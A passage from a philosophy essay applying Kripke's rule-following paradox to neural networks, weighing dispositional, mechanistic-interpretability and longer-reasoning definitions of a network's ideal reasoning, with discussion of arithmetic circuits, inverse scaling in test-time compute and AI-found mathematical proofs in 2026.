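Boghossian argues that no definition in terms of ideal conditions can succeed. He imagines Neil, who means *horse* by "horse" but is disposed to apply the word to horsey-looking cows on dark nights. If the word meant whatever Neil applies it to, it would mean "horse or cow", and he would never be mistaken. A theorist therefore has to find conditions in which Neil would apply it only to horses, and describe them without semantic terms such as "means" or "believes that", because the definition is supposed to explain facts about meaning and belief.

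The difficulty is that people's judgments depend on their other beliefs. Someone might mistake a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because they believe that magpies look like this, or that there are no other birds nearby. They might even believe that the Pope is always right and that he has called this bird a magpie. Infinitely many sets of beliefs could produce the mistake. To exclude them all in non-semantic terms, the theorist would have to say in those terms what it is to have each belief. Someone who could do that would already have a theory of content and wouldn't need the definition.

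Epistemic intensions avoid part of this problem. A canonical description specifies the animal's structure down to its molecules, so darkness and disguises don't affect the network's verdict. But other background information can mislead a network. A prompt might state that "+" stands for quus in this exercise, or the training text might have contained false claims about magpies.

For a network, unlike for Neil, a theorist could in principle list the good prompts token by token, without using any semantic terms, because only finitely many prompts fit in the context window. But the theorist would have to know what "+" means to write the list. Someone who thought that the network meant quus could list only prompts that lead it to answer as quus requires, such as the one about the exercise. Both lists would avoid semantic terms, but we couldn't tell from them who was right about the meaning. A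 simpler rule, such as "give the network the bare sum with no other text", is harder to manipulate in this way, but it doesn't prevent the network from making errors.

### Why some dispositions should count more than others

Guardo argues that even if a dispositionalist found conditions in which people's answers always matched addition, this wouldn't be enough. Somebody might be disposed to answer 125 to 68 + 57 when clear-headed and 5 when under the influence of LSD. They have both dispositions now, so the theorist has to explain why only the first matters to what they mean. Saying that 125 is the right answer would be circular. Guardo compares the dispositionalist's claim with the claim that the brain stores general knowledge in the neocortex. Neuroscientists can support their claim with brain scans and studies of patients with lesions, and someone proposing a theory of meaning should be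 able to justify its claims too.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a bolder objection to Warren. Someone could have all the dispositions he describes and yet mean a function other than addition, in which case their answers would be consistently wrong. It suggests that Warren could exclude this case only by including "the person means addition" among the normal conditions. But Warren's theory *identifies* meaning addition with having these dispositions, so he can deny that the case is possible. Guardo's objection is harder to answer, because Guardo only asks for a reason to accept the identification.

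The same question arises for networks even when nothing resembles drunkenness or LSD. With the tomato in the bowl, the network was disposed to say "no" immediately and "yes" after 1,000 tokens of reasoning. Given the two settings, both dispositions are equally facts about its weights. We may well think the considered answer is better, but the network's disposition to give it doesn't make it better.

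### Rule-following in recent work on language models

Barman and colleagues anticipate the reply that training gives a model dispositions that cover new cases. They ask how we could know that a model has a "plus" disposition rather than a "quus" one, and what justifies assuming that new cases will resemble the training data. They conclude that success on a finite test, even one with unfamiliar questions, doesn't establish that a model has acquired a rule.

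They recommend testing separately whether models can form general rules and whether they can apply them. In one experiment, models turned a word problem into a formula and then used their own formula to solve another problem of the same form. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B got 91.6% and 90.2% of the new problems right when they solved them directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their formulas. The test therefore showed a difference between the models that ordinary scores did not show. But the test is still finite, so a sceptic could find quus-like rules that fit its results as well.

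Kripke's solution, offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, appeals to a community in which speakers correct one another. Barman and colleagues note that a benchmark test checks a model only against a fixed record of past judgements, without continuing correction. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) also emphasises interaction between individuals, and treats rules as models of regularities in behaviour rather than as its source. On that view, "this network adds" may be a convenient summary of what the network does, with no deeper fact that rules out windowed addition.

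Boghossian objects to defining correctness as agreement with the community, because communities make systematic mistakes too. If one person can mistake a cow for a horse on a dark night, 17,000 people can make the same mistake. For networks, this definition would also make content depend on facts outside the network, so copies whose users corrected them differently could differ in content.

Tanswell and Berg (2025) apply the rule-following paradox to mathematics. They argue that proofs generated by language models can never give us properly mathematical justification, and that neither human checking nor computer verification can fix this. Their claim doesn't affect the theorem's epistemic intension, because a valid proof is a warrant whatever produced it. Kripke's sceptic raises a different doubt, about whether the network's own symbols express the theorem.

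In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that the outputs would have literal meanings only if the models had certain kinds of intentions, which they cannot plausibly have. If this is right, a network's sentence "68 + 57 = 125" has no epistemic intension, and no definition of ideal reasoning could give it one. But even if a network did have intentions, Kripke's sceptic could still ask whether it intended to use "+" for addition or for quus.

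## Do a network's internal mechanisms show which of its answers are mistakes?

We can inspect a network far more thoroughly than we can inspect a person. Anyone who has the weights can read every number in the computation, switch off any part of it, and rerun it on the same input. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* use this access to identify the algorithms that trained networks use. Their work suggests another definition of ideal reasoning. Under this definition, a network's competence at a task is its mechanism for that task, and ideal reasoning is that mechanism running without interference from the rest of the network. A wrong answer is then a mistake if interference caused it.

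### Competence and performance

This proposal relies on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* describes competence as the internal rules and states that explain a capacity, often in idealized terms, and performance as what the system does. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate "swim". A listener who gets lost in a sentence with four nested clauses has run out of working memory but still knows the grammar. But someone who speaks only English and can't follow Mandarin lacks the relevant knowledge.

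Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They define competence as the computational capacity to meet a normative standard under ideal conditions. We can't use this to define ideal reasoning, because it already mentions a standard and ideal conditions. However, they also suggest looking at what caused a failure. A failure counts against a system's competence if its cause lies in the parts that explain the system's successes, but it may not if the cause lies in other parts. They call it *mechanistic interference* when a network has learned a mechanism that solves a problem but a separate process disrupts it.

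*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests a simpler approach, which is to locate a model's competence in the probabilities it assigns to strings of text and its performance in its answers to prompts. This works well for grammar, where a model may give "every child has studied" a higher probability than "every child have studied" and still do badly when a user asks which sentence is better. It doesn't help when a network gives its highest probability to a wrong total, and we then have to look at how the network arrived at that total.

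### A network with one algorithm

The clearest case comes from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, where 100 + 20 is 7. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers in training. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%.

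Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network did this:

1. It turns each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes *ak*/113 of a full turn, for some fixed whole number *k*.
2. It combines the angles for *a* and *b* into the angle for *a* + *b*, using standard trigonometric identities.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of the angle for *a* + *b* − *c*. The cosine is largest when *c* is correct.

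The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results, so the score for *c* is roughly

Σₖ αₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

where each αₖ is a positive number that sets how much that value of *k* counts. If they all count equally, with αₖ = 1, then for 100 + 20 the answer 7 scores 5, and its neighbour 8 scores about −2.

This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the parts of the scores that didn't belong to the five values of *k*, the network's loss (a measure of its error) fell by 70%. So the deleted parts had been making the network's answers slightly worse, as we would expect if they were interference.

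The earlier stages of the network's training support the proposal even better. The algorithm formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, but performance on unseen pairs hardly improved until the network began to lose its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes these answers as "noise" that hampered the general algorithm. If we stopped training after 9,000 passes, the network would still fail on most unseen pairs, and its answers alone would give us little reason to interpret them as attempts at addition. Its mechanism would give us a reason and let us classify the failures as interference from the memorised answers, which a definition based only on dispositions to answer would miss.

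Even here, the weights don't settle which mechanism interferes with the other. Memorisation is also a mechanism, and its answers are correct for the pairs the network was trained on, so one could instead say that the trigonometry interferes with it. Millière and Rathkopf would reply that competence requires generality, so a giant lookup table of sums wouldn't amount to competence at addition. That is a sensible standard for judging mechanisms, but it isn't a further fact about this one.

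Another problem is that the researchers identified the algorithm in the half-trained network by looking for the five values of *k* they had found in the finished network. Later training is an external fact, since two copies of the half-trained network could then be trained differently. A definition that uses only the weights would have to identify the algorithm from the half-trained network alone. This may be possible once the algorithm has largely formed.

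Finally, modular addition is unusually easy to idealize. Nanda and colleagues could check all 12,769 pairs of inputs, which left no unchecked sums for Kripke's sceptic to reinterpret. No one could do the same for ordinary addition, because it has infinitely many sums.

### A collection of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and their mechanisms may be less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models with up to 70 billion weights. They first searched for a *circuit*, a small set of connected parts that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. In Llama3-8B, the circuits accounted for 96% of the full model's performance on the four basic operations, by a measure based on how strongly the model favours the correct answer.

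Nikankin and colleagues then examined the most important neurons in these circuits. (A neuron is a small unit of the network that outputs a single number.) About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to get most arithmetic problems right. For each operation, they classified 91% of these 3,200 neurons as *heuristics*, which respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. On the prompt "226 − 68 =", for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of all the answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each of these neurons raises the score of 158 a little, and together they give it the highest score.

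To test this account, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one heuristic type at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fitted the heuristic, and by less on other sums. The researchers also compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The sums it got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average, but those heuristics gave slightly less total support to the correct answer.

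Such errors count against the model's competence by Millière and Rathkopf's test, because they come from the same neurons that produce its correct answers. Suppose the model answers 168 to "226 − 68 =" because the neurons that promote 158 respond too weakly. We could make it answer 158 by strengthening those neurons, weakening the ones that promote 168, or adding a new heuristic. But to call any of these changes a correction, we must already know that 158 is the right answer. We can't learn from the heuristics which answer they are supposed to produce, so we have to get the target function, subtraction, from elsewhere.

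Nikankin and colleagues searched for the circuits using only sums that the model got right, so that the circuits would contain only parts responsible for correct answers. This is a reasonable way to study how the model succeeds, but selecting those sums required an answer key, so we can't use a circuit found this way to identify mistakes independently of that key.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce the errors that models naturally make. The circuits researchers had found by hand, and most of those found by automated methods, preserved the correct behaviour but didn't adequately account for the errors. If the search looked only for the causes of correct answers, it would tend to leave out the causes of errors wherever they were, so the result would not be good evidence that the errors come from interference outside the circuit.

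It is also hard to say which parts belong to a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were built from large components, switching off one task's circuit reduced accuracy on that task about as much as switching off another task's circuit did. Circuits made of single neurons were more specific to their tasks, but varied more within the same task. If we use large components, almost any failure will involve parts that also explain the successes, so very little will count as interference. With single neurons, more failures could fall outside the circuit. The same error might therefore count as a lack of competence at one scale and as interference at the other.

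### How a model says it adds 36 and 59

We might try to find the target by examining which method the network uses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, calculated 36 + 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used a memorised table of one-digit sums to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

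When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, its reply described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found that the model had used a different one. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums separately, as training adjusted its weights to produce correct answers.

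A network's description of its method is poor evidence of its mechanism, but it is still relevant to the network's abilities. A network that can describe carrying may also be able to carry if it writes out the columns. Its weights would then support two methods of addition, which could give different answers to a long sum. We would need a reason to treat one method as the network's competence and the other as a source of error. Barman and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's totals and written steps can differ in whether they are correct.

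The two processes in Haiku also make the contrast between algorithms and heuristics less sharp. Neither process could add on its own, but together they amount to an exact method of addition if the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum and the last digit is always right. An estimate of 89 for 36 + 59 is 6 away from the true sum, so the combination would produce 85, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 89, instead of 95.

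Lindsey and colleagues caution that their tools give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The tools also work on a simplified copy of the model, so they check their findings by intervening on the original. In one case, the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume, which meant adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the internal feature for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature seems to have the same function here as in explicit sums, which is some evidence that it contributes to a general ability to add.

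### An addition module in Llama

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a more unified picture of arithmetic in language models. It studied Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues used, and found 28 neurons in one layer that help the model add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked for the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. Switching off the 28 neurons cut its accuracy at ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of this kind in the layer, more than 99% of them, left it at 86%.

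The neurons form groups that each calculate the sum modulo a different number: 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The interpretability company Goodfire explains in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the model represents a number by its position on a set of circles, one for each modulus. The largest circle could in principle distinguish all the numbers from 1 to 100, but neighbouring numbers are very close together on it. The circle for odd and even numbers may help separate 17 from 16 and 18. When Feucht and colleagues switched off just the two neurons for odd and even sums, the model's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring answers.

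A network's arithmetic can be described as an algorithm or as a collection of heuristics. A neuron that responds to odd sums looks like a heuristic on its own, but it also has a definite role in the larger calculation. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models add by rotating numbers, much as Nanda's network does. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) still presents heuristic neurons and a single coherent algorithm as competing accounts. I suspect the two accounts often describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. If so, whether an error counts as part of the mechanism may depend on which description we choose.

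The months task shows how the proposal can succeed. Llama-3.1-8B gives a wrong answer when asked for the month twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues copied part of its internal state from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, and the model answered 30, which is the correct sum of 20 and 10. Across the months task, such interventions produced the correct sum 63% of the time, including for questions that the model had answered wrongly. In these cases, the model had added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. (For 30, the answer is June.)

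Whether the mistake counts against the model's competence therefore depends on which task we have in mind. It wasn't an error in addition, but it does count against the model's competence at finding months, because converting sums into months is part of how the model gets the other months questions right.

The module alone also doesn't establish that the model is adding. All six moduli divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the probabilities of both 14 and 114 rose, and in some interventions the answer that was 100 too high became more probable than the correct one. The six circles fit addition modulo 100 as well as they fit ordinary addition, so other parts of the model must supply the hundreds. The researchers think they probably missed some neurons with larger moduli.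 Finding them would rule out addition modulo 100, but with any finite set of circles, a quus-like function could still differ from addition on larger sums.

Goodfire calls its account "compelling, but incomplete" because the researchers had to make the circles many times larger than normal to control the model's answers. The models in all these studies are also much weaker than the best current ones. Their mechanisms are examples of what training can produce, but the best current models may add differently.

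### Measuring how well a mechanism approximates a rule

Defenders of the proposal can accept that few networks contain a perfect algorithm. A mechanism made of heuristics might still approximate addition better than it approximates any rival function. Its competence would then be addition, and its departures from addition would be mistakes. This reply is good, but it needs a measure of how close a mechanism is to a rule.

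How well a rule matches a network's answers isn't enough to show which answers are mistakes. Suppose a network correctly adds every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, except that it doesn't carry when both numbers end in 9. There are 100 such pairs out of 10,000. Ordinary addition matches 99% of the network's answers, but a rule with an exception for these pairs matches all of them. However many errors a network makes, some rule matches all its answers.

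We could subtract points for each exception in a rule:

| Rule | Agreement | Score with 0.5 points off per exception | Score with 2 points off per exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 99 | 99 |
| Addition, but without carrying when both numbers end in 9 | 100% | 99.5 | 98 |

The network follows the second rule and makes no mistakes under the smaller penalty, but adds and makes 100 mistakes under the larger one. We can't tell from the weights which penalty to use. We also can't tell from them what counts as an exception, because someone who took the second rule as basic would have to describe addition as the rule with an exception.

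The choice of test sums matters too. If we used shop prices, and both prices ended in 9 in half of the test pairs, addition would match only 50% of the network's answers. We could weight all pairs equally only if we limited the test to finitely many whole numbers. If we used the sums that people usually ask the network to do, our measure would depend on facts external to the network.

A better measure would also use the network's internal states. The errors with 9s could come from a general carrying mechanism plus a separate neuron that suppresses the carry. They could also come from a table with 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, in which the entry for 9 and 9 is wrong. The two networks would give the same answers, but only the first would have a carrying mechanism that we could restore by removing a neuron. In the second, the wrong entry works exactly as the other 99 do.

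Feucht and colleagues use a measure of this kind. They propose an algorithm with intermediate steps, such as "the input month", and search for the part of the network's state that corresponds to each step. They then swap that part between two prompts and check whether the answer changes as the algorithm predicts. Just before the layer that contains the 28 neurons, the swaps for the months, weekdays and hours tasks worked more than 95% of the time. This is much stronger evidence that the network uses the algorithm than correct answers alone. However, the method tests only algorithms that a researcher has thought of, and the search selects the parts of the state that best fit the proposed algorithm. The number 28 also depends on the researchers' threshold for including a neuron.

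Other measures have their own problems. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) scores how closely the number circles in Llama-3.1-8B match ideal circles, and finds that further training sharpens them. The score is precise, but it only measures closeness to a shape the researchers have already chosen. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a standard score for circuits can favour the wrong one. Across four methods of finding circuits, the score was better for the candidate that behaved worse in 13.2% to 24.4% of comparisons. To isolate a circuit, researchers replace the signals from the rest of the network, which changes the conditions in which the circuit runs. The proposal has the same difficulty, because "running without interference" also means running in conditions that never normally occur in the network.

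Symmetry might give us a more principled way to choose between rules. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) takes up Kripke's question of what could justify extending a pattern one way rather than another. It studies functions on lists that behave predictably when we remove some items. Reversing a list is an example, since deleting all the 3s before or after reversing it gives the same result. Addition is symmetric in a different way, because the rule for adding two digits and a carry is the same in every column. Windowed addition, which switches to 5 for very long sums, lacks this symmetry.

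Addition treats every column the same way. This symmetry seems to me a good reason to think addition is the better rule to follow, and the reason doesn't depend on how a researcher describes the rules. But a network's mechanism may not have this symmetry. If it handles the third column differently from the second, we still have to decide whether the difference is a mistake.

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods that match internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that interpretation should be based on behaviour. The studies of arithmetic partly support them, since researchers used the models' answers at every stage to decide what the neurons were doing. But the half-trained network and the months task show that mechanisms can also reveal an ability that is not apparent from the answers.

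These successes depended on knowing in advance what addition is. Epistemic intensions also require verdicts about words such as "knowledge", for which nobody has a satisfactory definition. Suppose a network classifies Smith as knowing that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Inside it, we find one group of neurons that makes "knows" more likely because Smith's belief is true and justified, and another that makes it less likely because the belief is true only by luck. The second group has the smaller effect, so the network outputs "knows". This resembles the failures that Nikankin and colleagues found in subtraction, but in that case we could work out that 158 was correct without consulting the network. We can call the second group's response too weak only if we have already decided that Smith lacks knowledge.

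## Does longer reasoning bring a network closer to ideal reasoning?

If a friend misjudged the case of Smith and the Ford, we would probably ask them to think about it more. We can likewise let a network reason for longer, without changing its weights or identifying which neurons caused the mistake. Perhaps ideal reasoning is the limit of letting the network reason for longer and longer, and the ideal verdict is the one it settles on.

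### Running a network until its verdict settles

We can call this definition *procedural idealization*. We give the network a description D and a sentence S, ask whether S is true if D is, and repeat the question with larger and larger reasoning budgets. The verdict settles on "true" if, beyond some budget, the network is always more likely to answer "true" than "false". In the tomato example, the network's usual answer changed from "no" to "yes" when its budget rose from zero to 1,000 tokens. That answer may change again at larger budgets, but the verdict settles on "yes" if the usual answer is eventually "yes" and stays that way.

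No finite number of runs can prove that a verdict has settled, since a larger budget might reverse it. The definition can still fix a fact that is hard to discover, but it has to specify the procedure we are extending. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that keep a model's weights frozen and vary the computation used to answer. The budget can be a number of samples, reasoning steps, rounds of verification or tool calls. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes running a model many times in parallel, having it refine one line of reasoning, and letting it decide how long to think. A budget of a million tokens could therefore mean a thousand short attempts or a single long one.

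A theorist has to fix at least seven settings. Each can be a stipulated choice, but careless wording turns it into an external fact:

| Setting | As a stipulated choice | As an external fact |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule | Always pick the most likely token | Whatever rule the operator uses |
| Budget schedule | Start at 1,000 tokens and keep doubling | As many tokens as the user pays for |
| Prompt | One fixed wording for every scenario | The user's own wording |
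| Stopping rule | Stop after ten budgets in a row give the same verdict | Stop when the user is satisfied |
| Voting | Take the most common answer in 101 runs | Take a vote among the copies now in use, each with its own notes |
| Tools | A particular calculator program | A live web search |
| Proof checker | A named version of a program, with fixed axioms | Whichever program mathematicians currently trust |

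Only the choices in the right-hand column can give duplicate networks different verdicts. A web search would also let the network look up the answer, so its verdict would no longer be a priori.

Even a tool that doesn't compromise narrowness can cause a problem. If we give a calculator to the network that never carries when it adds, it will answer "19 + 19" correctly, but the calculator will have done the arithmetic. We want to know what the network's own reasoning leads to, and a powerful enough tool could supply every verdict by itself.

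Longer reasoning tends to stop helping after a point. The model in *s1* (2025) solved 57% of the problems in a mathematics competition when it used 7,320 tokens of reasoning on average. With every method tested there, accuracy eventually levelled off, or the method failed because the length of the reasoning could no longer be controlled or the context window was full. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), no general law predicts how much a model gains from extra computation. The gain depends on the difficulty of the question, the accuracy of any feedback and the decoding settings, among other things.

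Some procedures can't make use of an unlimited number of tokens. Suppose a network always picks the most likely token and drops the oldest token whenever its window is full. Only finitely many texts fit in the window, so the network must eventually either stop or repeat a text it has already had there. If it repeats one, it will loop forever, and its verdict will settle only because of the loop.

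### Voting and checking

As the number of independent runs grows, a vote among them becomes almost certain to pick the answer the network gives most often, even if that answer is wrong. If a network is right in 60% of its runs, the majority of 101 runs will be right about 98% of the time. If it is right in only 40% of its runs, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

In the tomato example, the majority vote would almost certainly be "no" if each run answers immediately, and "yes" if each run reasons for 1,000 tokens first. Adding more runs would make each result more certain, but the two results would still disagree.

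A proof checker works very differently, because a single success is enough. If each attempt has probability *p* of producing a valid proof, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, the chance of at least one success in *n* = 5,000 attempts is over 99%. A vote among the answers would discard the few correct ones, but a checker can pick them out. This is why AI can be extremely reliable in mathematics, where a program can recognise a correct answer, without being equally reliable about what counts as knowledge.

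### What written steps add to a single pass

There is also a theoretical reason to expect written reasoning to help. The *transformer*, the architecture behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, even when a problem needs a longer chain of steps. Each layer processes all the tokens in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. Without any, it can solve only problems in a fairly small class called TC⁰. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve if it has a reasonable number of parts. If standard conjectures in complexity theory are right, this excludes finding out whether a route exists between two places on an arbitrarily large map of one-way streets. For an input of *n* tokens, the results are as follows:

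| Number of written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log *n* | Slightly more at best, and still not the route problem if standard conjectures hold |
| Proportional to *n* | Every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite set of states can solve, and some others |
| Any polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems in P |

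P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The proof that transformers can solve all of them shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. The transformer writes one token to record each step of the machine, so it simulates *t* steps by writing *t* tokens. To read a position on a tape, it retrieves the symbol from the last step that wrote there. Conversely, if a transformer writes only polynomially many tokens, an ordinary computer can simulate its whole calculation in polynomial time, so the transformer can't solve problems outside P.

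Longer reasoning could help with some of the verdicts that epistemic intensions require. For example, counting the ballots in an election described particle by particle might take a huge but polynomial number of steps. A transformer that answered immediately might have too little depth for the calculation, but some transformer could do it by writing out the steps.

The proof assumes an idealized transformer whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. Each attention head divides its attention equally among some of the earlier tokens and ignores the rest, and it can't attend to the current token. The transformer also rescales its internal numbers in a slightly more flexible way than usual. Some of these assumptions may not matter much. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a related result in which written steps let transformers with fixed precision solve problems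 that would otherwise need many more layers. The proof also lets the text grow without limit, which is a bigger departure from practice. A real network has a finite context window, and as we saw with long sums, there are several ways to extend it, which may lead to different answers.

Even without that difficulty, the theorem shows only that for each problem in P, there are weights that solve it. But the network we are studying has only the weights it got from training. If it never carries digits with those weights, a million extra tokens give it room to carry but don't make it do so. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical, though that matters less for an idealization.

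Finding a proof may be harder than checking one. A computer can check a fully written-out proof in polynomial time, but nobody knows whether it can always find a proof of a given length in polynomial time. This question is one form of the P versus NP problem.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often did worse after reviewing their own answers without outside feedback. Developers later trained models to reason at length, and these used extra tokens much better. But even these models sometimes did worse when allowed more tokens.

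Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks to elicit this. In the simplest, the prompt contained something like "you have an apple and an orange", some irrelevant statements about probabilities, and a question about how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it reasoned for longer. In their written reasoning, models considered the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

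The effect depended on how the researchers varied the reasoning budget. In one set-up, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they set no amount, took five answers to each question, and compared the shortest with the longest. With five distracting statements, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, fell from 70% to 30% in the second set-up but did not fall this way in the first. The second set-up is weaker evidence that length causes errors, since a run may become long because it has already gone wrong. The difference is still a problem for procedural idealization, because "reason for longer" describes at least two procedures, and the same weights can improve under one and get worse under the other.

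Accuracy also didn't always move in one direction. On logic puzzles that involved working out facts such as who lives in which house, Claude Opus 4 first improved as the requested budget grew, then got worse, then recovered. A theorist who stopped at the dip would have mistaken it for the final result. The budget was large enough for the puzzles. Gema and colleagues estimated that the largest ones needed 64 deductions of about 100 tokens each, or 6,400 tokens, and allowed 16,000 for reasoning.

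In another task, which bears directly on philosophical thought experiments, the researchers disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes. For example, they told models that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the Birthday Paradox and began a complicated calculation, although the answer was one. OpenAI's o3 did better when they added distracting statements, apparently because these made the paradox harder to recognise.

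Longer reasoning could mislead a network that recognises Twin Earth in our question about XYZ. With a small reasoning budget, the network might just apply its word "water" to the case, but a larger budget would give it time to recall Putnam's paper and defend the paper's conclusion. We couldn't assume that the longer answer was closer to the epistemic intension of the network's sentence.

These results don't show that long reasoning is generally harmful, because Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer. On standard arithmetic tests, the same models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer. When the task was to predict students' grades, a few worked examples largely removed the problem. The models also date from 2025, and current ones are far stronger. Still, the tested models' failures show that a larger reasoning budget doesn't necessarily bring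 a network closer to the right answer, which is enough to undermine a definition that treats a larger budget as inherently better.

### The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026

Long reasoning by AI is now very powerful in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of new results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 results from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given the model. They estimated that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, very roughly 60 to 1,200 times the largest reasoning budget in the experiments with apples and oranges. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from one prompt to a single agent.

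One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than a standard method of approximation is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computer science. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She found the paper horribly written, but said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", which the network could not have copied from its training text.

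A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released one he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis is, roughly, that the prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they would be if they were placed at random, with fewer of them among larger numbers. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it became the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to check each step.

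Fermat's Last Theorem was therefore a priori long before anyone could prove it, and the Riemann hypothesis, which is still unproven, is already a priori if a proof exists. A definition that relied on a network's immediate answers, or on what human experts could establish at the time, would miss this. Procedural idealization with a large budget and a proof checker gets it right, so for a priori questions of this kind it is clearly better than the other definitions we have tried.

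However, the proofs are only indirect evidence about what happens when *one* network reasons for longer, because developers have also changed the weights greatly since 2023 through more training and better training methods. A model from 2023 might have needed an extremely long time to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or might never have found one. Procedural idealization concerns what a given set of weights would conclude, and a better network's success doesn't show what a worse one would conclude.

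The work also drew on suggestions from Alpöge, who set its direction before Claude overtook him, so not everything came from the weights. In the October results, the model had produced nothing for more than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems that OpenAI chose to publish. We wouldn't conclude that those problems have no answer, or that the network's sentences about them are indeterminate, because the model might have solved more of them with more time. There is no time limit after which a missing answer would show either of these things.

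### What the proof checker contributes

A checked proof is more stable than ordinary reasoning. If a network concludes that Smith lacks knowledge, another thousand tokens of reasoning might reverse that conclusion. Further reasoning might also lead the network to misjudge a valid proof, but it can't make the proof invalid, and if the axioms are consistent, no other valid proof will prove the negation. So once the procedure finds a proof of a theorem, we know the verdict at all larger budgets.

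Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that one independent checker processed the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that several AI results without Lean certificates had failed, but none with a certificate had needed to be retracted. Leech and colleagues counted three withdrawals from the October collection within days, and 14 proofs that needed repairs. Even a network capable of these discoveries makes mistakes when it judges its own proofs.

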